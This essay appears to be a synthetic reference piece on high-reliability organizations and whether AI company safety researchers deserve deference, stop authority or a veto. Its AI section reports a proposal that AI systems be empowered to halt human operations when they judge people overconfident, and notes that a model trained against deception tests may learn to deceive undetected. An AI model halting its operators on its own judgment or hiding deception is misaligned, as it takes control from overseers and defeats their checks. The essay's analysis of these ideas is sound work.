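# Deference to Expertise and the Authority of Safety Researchers in AI Companies

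## What deference to expertise means in high-reliability organizations

Deference to expertise is the principle that a decision should pass to the person who knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The idea comes from research on high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous, complex technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples. Hospitals began to borrow from this research in the 2000s, and some writers on AI governance have since applied the principle to safety staff in AI companies.

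### The Berkeley studies and normal accident theory

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the research began in 1984 with three academics at the University of California, Berkeley: Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. They wanted to know why some organizations that did dangerous work every day had so few accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls an opening workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson, after which managers from the Navy, the federal air traffic control system and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, felt that they all faced the same challenges. Roberts gives the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third case, while Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*,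 give its management of the electricity grid. The team relied on intensive case studies because formal interviews and questionnaires only help researchers who already know roughly what to ask.

They were arguing with the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* had appeared in 1984. His normal accident theory, which started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in this sense when its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled when one failure sets off the next before anyone has time to understand it. In his view, backup equipment doesn't solve the problem because it adds complexity of its own.

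Rochlin and colleagues conceded that the theory seemed well grounded but pointed to organizations it did not seem to fit. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had taken 250,000 arrested landings. For each landing, crews had to set four engines by hand to match the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft, or about a million settings in all. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error.

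Perrow also argued that a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to work out what is going wrong, while a tightly coupled one needs fast, drilled obedience to a central plan. He thought no organization could supply both. The Berkeley researchers found organizations that alternated between the two, relying on hierarchy in routine operations and deferring to experience when the situation became demanding. They described this pattern as "nested authority". *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) traces the fifth of the HRO features below back to findings of this kind.

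Neither camp won the debate outright. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both can claim the same facts. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, while the long decline in crashes seems to support the Berkeley researchers.

### The five features and the change of name

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, wrote the paper that gave the field its standard list, together with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, in 1999. Sutcliffe later told AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, that they had come to think high reliability "more generalizable" than people had assumed. So they moved away from the details of ships and control rooms and described habits of attention that any organization might have:

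- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat each lapse or near miss as a sign of possible trouble elsewhere in the system.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they distrust tidy explanations and cross-check them.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they work to keep a shared picture of what is happening right now.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they prepare to contain the errors that they fail to prevent.
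- **Under-specification of structures:** they let rank give way to expertise when the situation demands it.

The fifth feature acquired its present name in *Managing the Unexpected*, which Weick and Sutcliffe first published in 2001. The feature appears as a "willingness to organize around expertise" in a summary adapted from that edition and hosted by Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. A later edition has a full chapter on "Deference to Expertise".

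Dekker and colleagues treat the old and new names as labels for the same thing, and they are probably right about the practice, but the emphasis shifted. "Under-specification" describes an organization that leaves partly open who will decide what, so that a warning from the bottom can get past the usual filters, whereas "deference" describes how people behave toward someone who knows more. The newer phrase is easier to remember but also easier to misread as meaning that a standing group of experts should be in charge, though the 1999 feature involves no such group. Leveson and colleagues' list of the five features has "deference to experience" instead, which is arguably closer to what the researchers saw at sea.

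### How authority moves and returns

An aircraft carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, and in routine work rank decides. Roberts states that decisions migrate to expertise in emergencies and "high-tempo" periods and stay hierarchical otherwise. Even in routine planning, though, officers from many units argue over the next day's flying, in person and by phone, until they agree, and superiors settle it by direct order only in the rare case of an impasse.

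During landings the crew talk constantly on several channels, and up to twelve people around the ship may be following the arresting-gear settings. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced crew members monitor this talk for deviations more than they listen to it, and react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit the expected routine. The person who notices the problem may well be very junior.

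Events on the flight deck can happen too fast for an appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flight operations at once, under the proper circumstances, without asking a superior first.

Afterwards the hierarchy resumes. Superiors may review and even criticize the sailor's judgment, but they do not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, recounts a similar case of a sailor whose report of a lost tool grounded all aircraft and who received a commendation for making it. The arrangement probably would not last if sailors were punished for false alarms, because they would wait until they were certain, and by then the aircraft would be on the deck.

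Rank still matters. Rochlin and colleagues call it the "lubricant" of the informal process because everyone's standing is stable and settled by known rules, so officers gain little by hoarding information or undermining one another. The practice also varied across the ship. The navigation bridge was run more formally, and Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from a similar rule.

### What counts as expertise

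Much of the expertise that people defer to in high-reliability organizations is knowledge of a particular situation, and it applies only while that situation lasts. A twenty-year-old sailor who halts flight operations may know no more about naval aviation than the officer in the tower, but has noticed something out of place on the deck, perhaps ten seconds before the officer does. Dekker and colleagues therefore describe decisions as moving to the people with "the information and experience at hand".

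Specialist learning also counts. The carrier article borrows a five-step scale of skill from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus. At the top step, "expertise", a person acts on intuition built up over years. Rochlin and colleagues place pilots and senior chief petty officers there, but most officers rotate through their posts too quickly to get past the step below. On this scale, the people giving the orders are often less expert in the task than the people who carry them out.

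Knowledge does little good if colleagues don't trust the person who has it. Roberts credits the ships' continuous training with building trust and credibility among coworkers as well as technical skill, and officers had to earn the respect of the senior enlisted specialists who taught them the job. Attentiveness also matters, because a veteran who has stopped monitoring the channel will miss a wrong setting that a newcomer hears.

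Expertise in this sense is specific to a problem, so a person who has it for one problem may not have it for the next. People disagree about how far the idea applies to those who study slow or unprecedented dangers.

### Four kinds of power

"Deference" could mean quite different things in an organization's rules. Four powers need separate names:

- An **advisory role** is the right to be heard before a decision, with no power over its outcome.
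- **Stop authority** is the power to halt work in progress at once, until someone has reviewed the problem.
- A **veto** is the power to withhold consent from a planned step, such as the training or release of an AI model, so that it cannot go ahead.
- An **override** is the power of someone else, usually a chief executive or board, to set a stop or a veto aside.

The carrier research describes stop authority most plainly. A sailor can suspend flights, but Rochlin and colleagues don't mention sailors having the power to decide when flying resumes or whether the mission was a good idea. What Roberts calls "management by exception" also includes something close to an override. Managers leave operational decisions to the people nearest the work, monitor them, and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong.

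In the carrier article, officers bargain to resist demands that would compromise the safety of their own units. The article describes no veto, and a superior can end the bargaining with an order.

When a decision migrates, as Roberts describes it, the best-informed person briefly holds the decision itself, including the choice of what to do next. This does not quite match any of these four powers. Stop authority is narrower because it only allows a pause, but far more people hold it, since everyone on the flight deck has it. The deck rule is therefore an imperfect illustration of deference to expertise, though it is the most vivid one in the literature.

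Later writers sometimes use the term in a much weaker sense. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, define deference to expertise as prioritizing the knowledge and input of the best-informed people. An organization could satisfy that definition by giving experts only an advisory role while executives make every decision.

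### The evidence

The original evidence comes from case studies of organizations that researchers chose for their good records. Roberts acknowledges that most researchers in the field still choose cases this way. A list of what successful organizations have in common cannot show which of those features caused the success. For example, nobody checked whether badly run ships also let junior sailors stop flights.

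Roberts adds that the team knew little of the organizations' histories, so it may not have recognized practices that had outlived their purpose. She illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an army gun crew, one of whom always stood to the side with an arm out and a fist clenched. No one could say why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the person in that position used to hold the horses. La Porte concluded in 1996 that the features might be necessary but not sufficient, and that they were not ready for simple application elsewhere.

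Leveson and colleagues raise a different objection, denying that the Berkeley cases were tightly coupled at all. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers kept aircraft far apart and divided the sky into separate sectors, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. If that is right, the cases are weaker evidence against Perrow than the Berkeley group supposed. It also suggests that a stop rule suited the flight deck because the planes usually had somewhere else to go.

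Hospitals provide the closest thing to a test of HRO ideas, since many adopted them deliberately and tracked the results. In *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*, Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018) studied Genesis Health System, where four of the five authors worked. Its program had seven elements: safety rounds, oversight teams, short safety meetings, safety coaches, recognition for "good catches", staff education and a "red rule", which in hospitals generally means a rule that, if broken, stops work until someone corrects the problem. Staff logged unusual occurrences, risk specialists and senior medical officers investigated them, and a committee evaluated the results. Over nine years the researchers saw "a steady drop" in serious safety events, but not a fall to zero.

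The study tracked one health system over nine years, so it cannot separate the program's effect from that of everything else that changed in that time. The organization that ran the program also judged which events were serious. The program's seven elements were introduced together, so the overall trend does not show what any one of them contributed. The red rule resembles stop authority, but none of the seven elements is deference to expertise as such.

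Runs without a serious safety event do occur elsewhere. Lurie Children's *Program Dramatically Improves Safety of Surgery for Children* (2026) reports 585 days and 39,654 operations without one at a Chicago hospital that had previously had one in about every 2,977 cases. At the old rate, the expected number would have been roughly 13, so luck probably doesn't explain the run. But here too the hospital introduced a series of measures, and any of them could have caused the improvement.

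Comparisons between hospitals are less encouraging. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals and found no association between overall high-reliability scores and serious harm to patients (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05, where 1 means no association). However, hospitals that scored higher on safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people take safety, tended to have less harm (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.42 to 0.95).

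Morales and colleagues searched the literature from 2016 to 2025 and found eleven studies that met their criteria, none of them a randomized trial. They judged the evidence favorable overall. The study with the largest comparison group compared 18 US veterans' facilities that had adopted HRO practices with 121 that had not yet adopted them. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events and gave better ratings on several measures of safety culture, but the two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events.

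In the review's summaries, only one of the eleven studies mentions deference to expertise by name. It consists of interviews with 53 doctors, nurses and managers in New Zealand about how they understand safety. None of the eleven studies isolated the effect of deference to expertise, which would require comparing units with similar training, staffing and reporting that differed in whether the best-informed or the most senior person made urgent decisions.

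## What AI safety-culture writing takes from the principle

Writers on AI began borrowing from HRO research in the late 2010s, before anyone had shown that deference to expertise by itself makes an organization safer. Most borrowed from it only briefly, in works about other subjects, and they took different parts of the research. None of the main texts uses the HRO principle to argue that safety researchers at an AI company should have a veto.

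### A right to halt, for people and machines

The earliest of these texts is about AI systems in use, such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes, so wherever an error could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organization (HRO).

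Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, came to the subject through Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons. *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), a popular version of Dietterich's note, credits the book. Scharre reported that the US Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers, which carry an autonomous defense system, after one of them, the Vincennes, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard.

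Dietterich summarizes all five HRO features and calls the fifth by its older name, under-specification of structures. Under the rules in this summary, team members make the decisions that fall within their own expertise, and "[a]ny person can raise an alarm and halt operations." Reports of anomalies spread through the whole organization instead of following a fixed path, in the hope that someone with the right knowledge will see them.

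Here even a recruit who knows very little can stop the work, but someone who understands the problem decides what to do next. That fits the carrier research fairly well, except that decisions on the carriers moved to people with expertise only when the tempo rose. Dietterich mentions no such limit, adding only that managers are always available. The omission is forgivable in so short a summary, but it makes deference look more like a standing grant of authority than it was on the carriers.

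Dietterich then draws three lessons for AI, none about the staff of an AI company. One is that engineers should build AI systems that themselves follow the HRO principles. Such a system would watch its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models, in case one contained a critical error, and help people improvise rather than execute a fixed policy. To defer to expertise, it would model its own expertise and each operator's, so that it could send a problem to the right person.

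Another lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. Dietterich's example is the South Wales Police, whose use of face recognition in 15 deployments at public events caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of the total. A police force might cope by having people check every alarm and keep the list of warrants accurate. An officer with a body camera who is confronting someone believed to be armed could not do this. The rule is closer to a veto than anything else in the note, but Dietterich does not say who would enforce it.

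The last lesson is that AI systems should monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency, bullheadedness, hubris and similar failings, and should be "empowered to halt operations" when they detect them. Dietterich does not explain who would review or could override such a halt. Judging by the face-recognition figures, a detector sensitive enough to catch nearly every case of something rare tends to produce mostly false alarms, and a hubris detector presumably would too. Halting can also be dangerous, for example when a cruiser under missile attack would have to suspend its defenses.

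In AIhub's *AI profiles an interview with Thomas Dietterich* (2019), Dietterich frames the underlying question as "Who should be in charge, the human or the AI?" This differs from asking whether a company's safety staff or its chief executive should be in charge, and for a while other writers stayed close to his question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), for example, suggests that researchers might someday turn HRO theories into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to AI systems.

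*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists seven HRO traits, including decentralized decision making. It also offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma about needing local freedom and central control at once: HROs decentralize decisions but centralize policy and culture, so that people acting on their own still share the same goals. If anything, this division is a reason not to give safety staff at an AI company a veto, because whether to release a new model looks more like a matter of policy, which HROs centralize, than an operating decision.

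### Worrying about failure, without deference

By 2023, writing on safety culture also covered the companies that build AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has a chapter on accidents that arise from the way an organization works, and its precedents include Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

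Hendrycks and colleagues' main passage on HROs is a single paragraph that emphasizes preoccupation with failure. They write that HROs consider worst cases even when these seem unlikely, and assume that some kinds of failure have not yet appeared. HROs also encourage people to report mistakes, scan for future risks and practice responding to surprises. The passage does not mention deference to expertise under either of its names. In the surrounding discussion of safety culture, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for committed leaders, personal responsibility and open discussion of risks without fear of retribution. An employee with those protections can speak up but has at most an advisory role.

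Hendrycks and colleagues add that HRO practices are "not a panacea" and that AI developers will have to go beyond them. Engineers understand nuclear reactors fairly well, they explain, but deep learning systems are not very reliable, and their inner workings are obscure even to the people who build them. They therefore want organizations to concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes, not only on preventing accidents.

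One of their examples resembles the situation the flight-deck rule was made for. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody halted it. Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story to show how accidents happen and do not propose stop authority as the remedy. Stop authority would have helped only if someone had been watching, as several people always are on a carrier.

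The overview makes a stronger proposal, that a chief risk officer should review decisions to train models or expand their deployment, but Hendrycks and colleagues borrow that role from finance and medicine rather than from HRO research.

### Why a borrowed safety culture fits AI badly

A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the dangers. Everyone on a flight deck can picture a bad landing, but people who work on AI disagree about which risks are real. Hendrycks and colleagues take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI, especially where these distract from how harm arises in existing systems. Such disagreement complicates any stop rule, because a manager who reviews a halt but does not recognize the same dangers as the employee who called it will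 see a string of false alarms.

Exposure to danger also keeps people careful. Deck crews, for example, work within reach of machinery that could kill them. Many of the harms people fear most from AI are rare, lie in the future or would fall mainly on strangers, so little in an ordinary working day reminds anyone of them. Routines such as checklists and drills could partly make up for this, but they suit hazards people already know how to handle, and it is hard to design a drill for a danger nobody has met.

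AI companies also start with habits from elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues trace some to academia ("publish or perish") and some to startups ("move fast and break things"), and warn that such norms are hard to change once established. In academic computer science, few researchers were used to thinking of their own work as hazardous. Commercial pressure also differs, because an airline knows that a serious safety problem can ground its fleet, while AI companies have had less reason to expect a safety problem to halt their operations.

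Companies can fix some of these problems. They can look for future risks through formal risk analysis, audits, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Done regularly, these could become the routines that AI work lacks. Audits are most useful where people already care about safety, since elsewhere staff learn to meet the requirements only on paper. Still, even at a hostile company, an audit can make weaknesses common knowledge. Companies would also need leaders who put safety first and new hires who care about it. None of these measures would change who makes the decisions.

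### The textbook version loses the halt

Deference to expertise reappeared a year later in Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), which covers all five HRO features in a chapter on safety engineering. Hendrycks explains under-specification of structures mainly as the rapid flow of information, then gives "deference to expertise" as another name for it, reasoning that employees can make decisions relating to their expertise wherever they stand in the hierarchy.

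In the textbook, all employees can also raise an alarm, whatever their seniority, but Dietterich had written that anyone could raise an alarm *and halt operations*. Without the power to halt operations, employees can only warn, and work can continue while managers consider the warning. Hendrycks does not comment on the change, so he may simply have been condensing. He keeps the right to decide within one's own expertise but does not say who settles whether a given decision falls within it. At an AI company, that could easily be the whole dispute, because a decision to release a model draws on knowledge of its dangers but also of customers, competitors and the law.

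For each of the other four features, Hendrycks suggests something that AI might contribute, such as detecting anomalies or creating surprise situations for training. He makes no such suggestion for deference to expertise until a later paragraph, which proposes that AI systems have models of their own and their operators' expertise so that problems reach the right people. The textbook discusses teams of humans and machines here rather than the authority of staff, and then raises doubts about how widely HRO theory applies.

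This follows Dietterich's 2018 note closely, but the textbook cites a different article. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) surveys eight technical ideas for making AI systems robust and does not discuss HROs. The citation is almost certainly a slip, since the 2018 note lists the textbook's five features in the same order and has a nearly identical sentence about models of expertise. Dietterich and Hendrycks had also worked together. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) lists Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, among the student collaborators on a talk that began with HROs.

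The mix-up matters only because it hides how few independent sources there are. The HRO paragraph in the 2023 overview is also close to Dietterich's wording, including the unobserved failure modes and the practice of managing surprise. Someone who found the same ideas in the note, the overview and the textbook might count three independent readings of the research on aircraft carriers and control rooms, when there is probably closer to one.

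### Outside critics and concerns that bind

A more recent text extends the principle to experts outside the company. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for how safety researchers should document and check their claims. Comparing this code with HRO research, Navaie links deference to expertise "in crises" to involving "whoever has the relevant knowledge" when a surprise occurs, and likens this to inviting outside experts to criticize research.

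The phrase "in crises" restores a condition that Dietterich and Hendrycks had both dropped. The comparison is loose because a critic of a research paper usually arrives after the work is done, has weeks to think, and cannot stop anything. Navaie ties the comparison to the code's eighth principle, but describes that principle as "epistemic hygiene" in one place and "decision relevance" in another. Epistemic hygiene includes devil's advocates and audits by people from other disciplines, so it is relevant to outside critics. Decision relevance is about stating what a finding does and does not imply for decisions, which has little to do with them.

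The case for outside critics is stronger than the analogy. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that pointed to an outside check of its main result, whether by replication, audit or red-teaming. The study had only one coder, and with so few papers the true share with such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose results may help to justify releasing a model. In this account, safety researchers' claims need checking, which is nearly the reverse of asking others to defer to them.

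Navaie's code does give safety staff one formal role. When researchers want to withhold material as too dangerous to publish, a committee has to approve the restriction. Navaie models the most formal version of this committee on the ethics boards that review medical research. At a company, the internal safety team may take the outside expert's place on the committee if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, although claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still require a named external reviewer. This role gives the team a say in what researchers publish, but not in whether the company trains or deploys a model. The most likely enforcers of the rest of the code are journals, funders and regulators, who could turn down papers or grant applications that ignore it.

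Kroll and colleagues come closest to asking for authority that binds a company. They observe that a safety culture can let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but that the junior pilot's decision holds only if the organization has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. Likewise, they argue that permission to raise a concern does not prevent the outcome. Prevention depends on whether the organization has agreed beforehand "to treat this concern as decisive" instead of debating it again each time.

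Kroll and colleagues' hardest case is the Challenger launch. A few engineers warned repeatedly that launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from controlling the decision. The engineers could, in effect, only advise. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissent needs protected channels, standing and a real capacity to affect decisions.

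Appointing an official critic does not guarantee any of this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or when colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise. They also warn, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, against treating culture as an operating system that an organization can install. If a company copied the flight-deck rule into its handbook, employees might still be afraid to use it.

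Kroll and colleagues have a mixed group of experts in mind. They value people who keep systems running, because maintenance work often reveals early signs of trouble, and they mention a study in which a sociologist was a particularly useful critic. They recommend high-level roles for safety personnel but don't say what people in those roles could block. An agreement to treat certain concerns as decisive would work as a veto if it covered planned training runs and releases and nobody could override it. They don't specify which concerns would qualify or who could raise them.

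### How far each text is from a veto

The table compares what each text takes from HRO research with a veto for safety researchers over training and release.

| Text | Experts meant | Power given | Distance from a veto for safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich | Members of teams that use AI, and the AI system itself | Decisions within one's expertise; stop authority for anyone | Far: the halt applies to operations under way, and safety researchers get no special role |
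| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody in particular | Reporting mistakes and discussing risks | Very far: deference does not appear |
| Hendrycks | All employees | Raising an alarm; decisions within one's expertise | Far: no right to halt, and no rule for whose expertise covers a release |
| Navaie | Outside experts | Criticism of research | Very far: the critics advise, and safety researchers are the ones they check |
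| Kroll and colleagues | Critics and people with operating knowledge | Influence on decisions, including concerns agreed in advance to be decisive | Nearest: a company could turn this into a veto, but the holder is unspecified |

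## Whether safety researchers are the experts the principle means

None of these texts shows that safety researchers are the people at an AI company who know most about a danger. The principle "defer to whoever knows most" supports deferring to safety researchers only if they are, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### Builders and safety researchers know different things

People who have spent months training a model know things about it that nobody else does, such as what data went into it, which training runs failed and which strange behaviors turned out to be bugs. If expertise means knowing the system, they have a better claim to be the experts than safety researchers do.

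*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, goes through a list of HRO principles and guesses which would carry over to AI companies. Its author expected deference to expertise to be complicated because the people most competent at designing AI may lack a "security/alignment mindset", roughly the habit of asking how a system could fail or deceive its makers, and not only whether it works. The post is openly tentative. Its author had read for about ten hours, and in a later self-review still had no clear model of how high reliability works. The post gives a reason to doubt the builders' judgment, but it doesn't say that safety researchers would decide better.

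There is some evidence that safety researchers and other machine-learning experts know different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew various concepts. Safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than academics and industry staff did, and the machine-learning concepts slightly less well. 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Those who worried least about catastrophe also knew the safety concepts least, though the survey can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or worried people learn the concepts. Only about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of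 them came from a single fellowship. The survey also measured familiarity with concepts, not knowledge of how particular models behave.

The HRO principle doesn't determine which of the two groups to defer to, because it depends on everyone agreeing on what the problem is. The builders probably know most about a drop in a model's coding scores, while the people who design tests for hidden dangerous abilities probably know most about whether the model could conceal one during testing. A decision to release the model involves both kinds of problem, so whoever describes the problem largely determines who counts as the expert.

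Reputation doesn't show whether safety researchers are the experts the principle means, either. *Principle 5*, the chapter on deference in a later edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, opens with a quotation that gives the minimum criterion of expertise as having a constituency that perceives you as an expert. Both computer scientists and snake oil salesmen meet that criterion. Long service is also a poor guide to expertise. Weick and Sutcliffe warn that people often have the same experience over and over and learn little from the repetitions. What mattered on the carriers was "specific knowledge of the event", a phrase they quote.

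Safety researchers can reply that specific knowledge about danger includes knowing how systems of this kind fail, and that looking for failures is their job. That is a fair argument for deferring to them on some questions, but it doesn't justify always deferring to them, because an engineer who has spent a month debugging a model may know more about one of its failures than a safety researcher who has just started testing it.

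### Who can see the whole system

Someone who knows one part of a system extremely well may not know how a decision there will affect the rest. Hendrycks's textbook raises this as a criticism of deference to expertise, which assumes that employees know enough to make the best decision locally, even though some decisions need information about the whole system.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) illustrates the point with the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but nobody making one knew how it would combine with the others. Researchers who study high reliability organizations had praised crews in which anyone who sees a problem "owns" it until someone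 solves it or takes it over. Dulac and colleagues think this works only in loosely coupled systems, and that in tightly coupled ones people who act alone can cause an accident.

They argue instead for a systems approach, which treats safety as a property of the whole system of people, machines and rules. An inspector can examine a valve to learn whether it is reliable, but that won't show whether the plant is safe. In STAMP, Leveson's version of the approach, analysts work from the top down. They identify the unsafe conditions to avoid, work out which constraints each level of the organization must place on the one below, and look for ways those constraints could weaken over time.

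This approach is awkward for safety researchers as well as builders. Kroll and colleagues complain that most AI safety work, including alignment, benchmarks and red-teaming, examines or improves the model, which is only one component of the system. A model that passes every test can still do harm once a company connects it to other software and gives it to hurried staff. On this view, a researcher who studies the model is another local expert, whose expertise covers only that component.

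But nobody else necessarily sees the whole either. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that no one, on or off an aircraft carrier, could know every task needed to fly its planes safely, and crews managed by dividing the work. A chief executive may know more than an evaluator about customers and competitors, but much less about a troubling test result.

The objection is also weaker against stopping work than against directing it. Dulac and colleagues accept that a junior sailor needs the power to abort a landing, but note that this power works in only one direction and that the conditions for using it are fairly simple. A sailor who waves off an aircraft doesn't need to understand the whole ship, as long as the aircraft can safely go around. An AI company would need to check that stopping is similarly safe, since delaying a release could, for example, delay the repair of a security flaw in the model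 already in use.

How much risk is acceptable is partly a moral and political question, and Dulac and colleagues say that engineers and scientists can inform the answer but cannot give a definitive one. Safety researchers may be the right people to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but that doesn't qualify them to decide what chance the public should bear.

### A technology nobody fully understands

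Experts on an aircraft carrier had a great deal of knowledge to draw on. Two HRO researchers, La Porte and Paula Consolini, wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac and colleagues use this description against HRO theory. They count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carrier aviation, such as jet aircraft, the angled deck and the steam catapult, and the improvements came in slowly. They contrast this with the Space Shuttle, which had a little over 4,000 critical components and, at any time, over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with unresolved problems. Foam had been falling off its fuel tank for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why.

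AI development looks much more like the Shuttle. In his textbook, Hendrycks likewise doubts that organizations operating new technologies can match the near-complete knowledge of the classic HROs, whose processes stayed largely the same for decades. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* adds that a mistake on a flight deck or in a hospital tends to cause an accident quickly, so people learn from it, while a mistake in AI research may not show for a long time. Its author suspected that designing new aircraft would be a better comparison than flying them, but did not know where to find research on it.

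In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that refinery engineers estimate risks from years of records and detailed causal models. AI companies lack these and use benchmarks instead. The engineer also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive without getting caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. A safety researcher could then learn less from hundreds of tests than a sailor learns from a hundred landings, because the sailor can see when a landing goes wrong.

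*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), an essay by a physicist turned safety researcher, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. The physicist used to work alongside engineers who built a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers knew exactly what the package had to measure, how often and how accurately. They had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and they designed tests to produce data that might contradict those models, not just a pass or fail.

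The physicist argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company, because its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. Yet the essay calls these methods "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time. One commenter replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. The physicist answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

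Weick and Sutcliffe say that people in HROs understand their own systems incompletely and cannot rely on trial and error, because the first error may be the last trial. If so, deference never required complete knowledge, only that some people know more than others. That is true, but people in HROs know far more about their systems than anyone knows about a new model. A chief petty officer who doesn't know everything about a ship has still watched thousands of aircraft land on it, and nobody has comparable experience with releasing a new model. A company therefore has less reason to trust anyone's assurance that a model is safe, whether it comes from a builder or a safety researcher, and much less reason to dismiss someone who has noticed that something is wrong.

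### When deference is the failure

A commenter on *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* drew nearly the opposite lesson from aviation. In the accident analyses the commenter had watched, captains repeatedly made serious mistakes that the rest of the crew were too timid to point out. The commenter saw deference to expertise as usually the cause of the problem in these cases, but granted that this may be specific to cockpits, where everyone has to meet a high minimum standard of skill.

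The captain in these accidents is the senior expert, but the copilot who can see that the aircraft is too low has the specific knowledge. The captain should have deferred to the copilot under the HRO principle. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a similar failure on a submarine, the USS Greeneville, which struck a Japanese fishing boat partly because the sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required it. The newsletter presents this as a high-reliability culture breaking down within hours.

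This defense is a little too convenient, because if we blame every accident caused by deference on deference to the wrong person, no accident can count against the principle. A wildfire that Weick and Sutcliffe describe is a better test, because people there did defer to the right person.

In May 2000 a crew lit a controlled burn near Los Alamos, New Mexico, that eventually destroyed 235 homes. At three in the morning, the man in charge asked for a fresh crew. The dispatcher should have deferred more to the person at the fire, but told him to wait until a supervisor arrived at seven. Later that morning Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, took over. Weick and Sutcliffe believe he deserved the deference he received and made good decisions, but they suggest that others may have watched the fire less carefully because they assumed he would notice anything important.

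A respected safety team could have the same effect on an AI company if engineers stopped looking for dangers themselves. The cockpit accidents are evidence for listening to junior people, and perhaps for letting them halt the work, but not for handing decisions to a recognized expert, even one who works on safety.

### Analysis: an unexplained result two days before release

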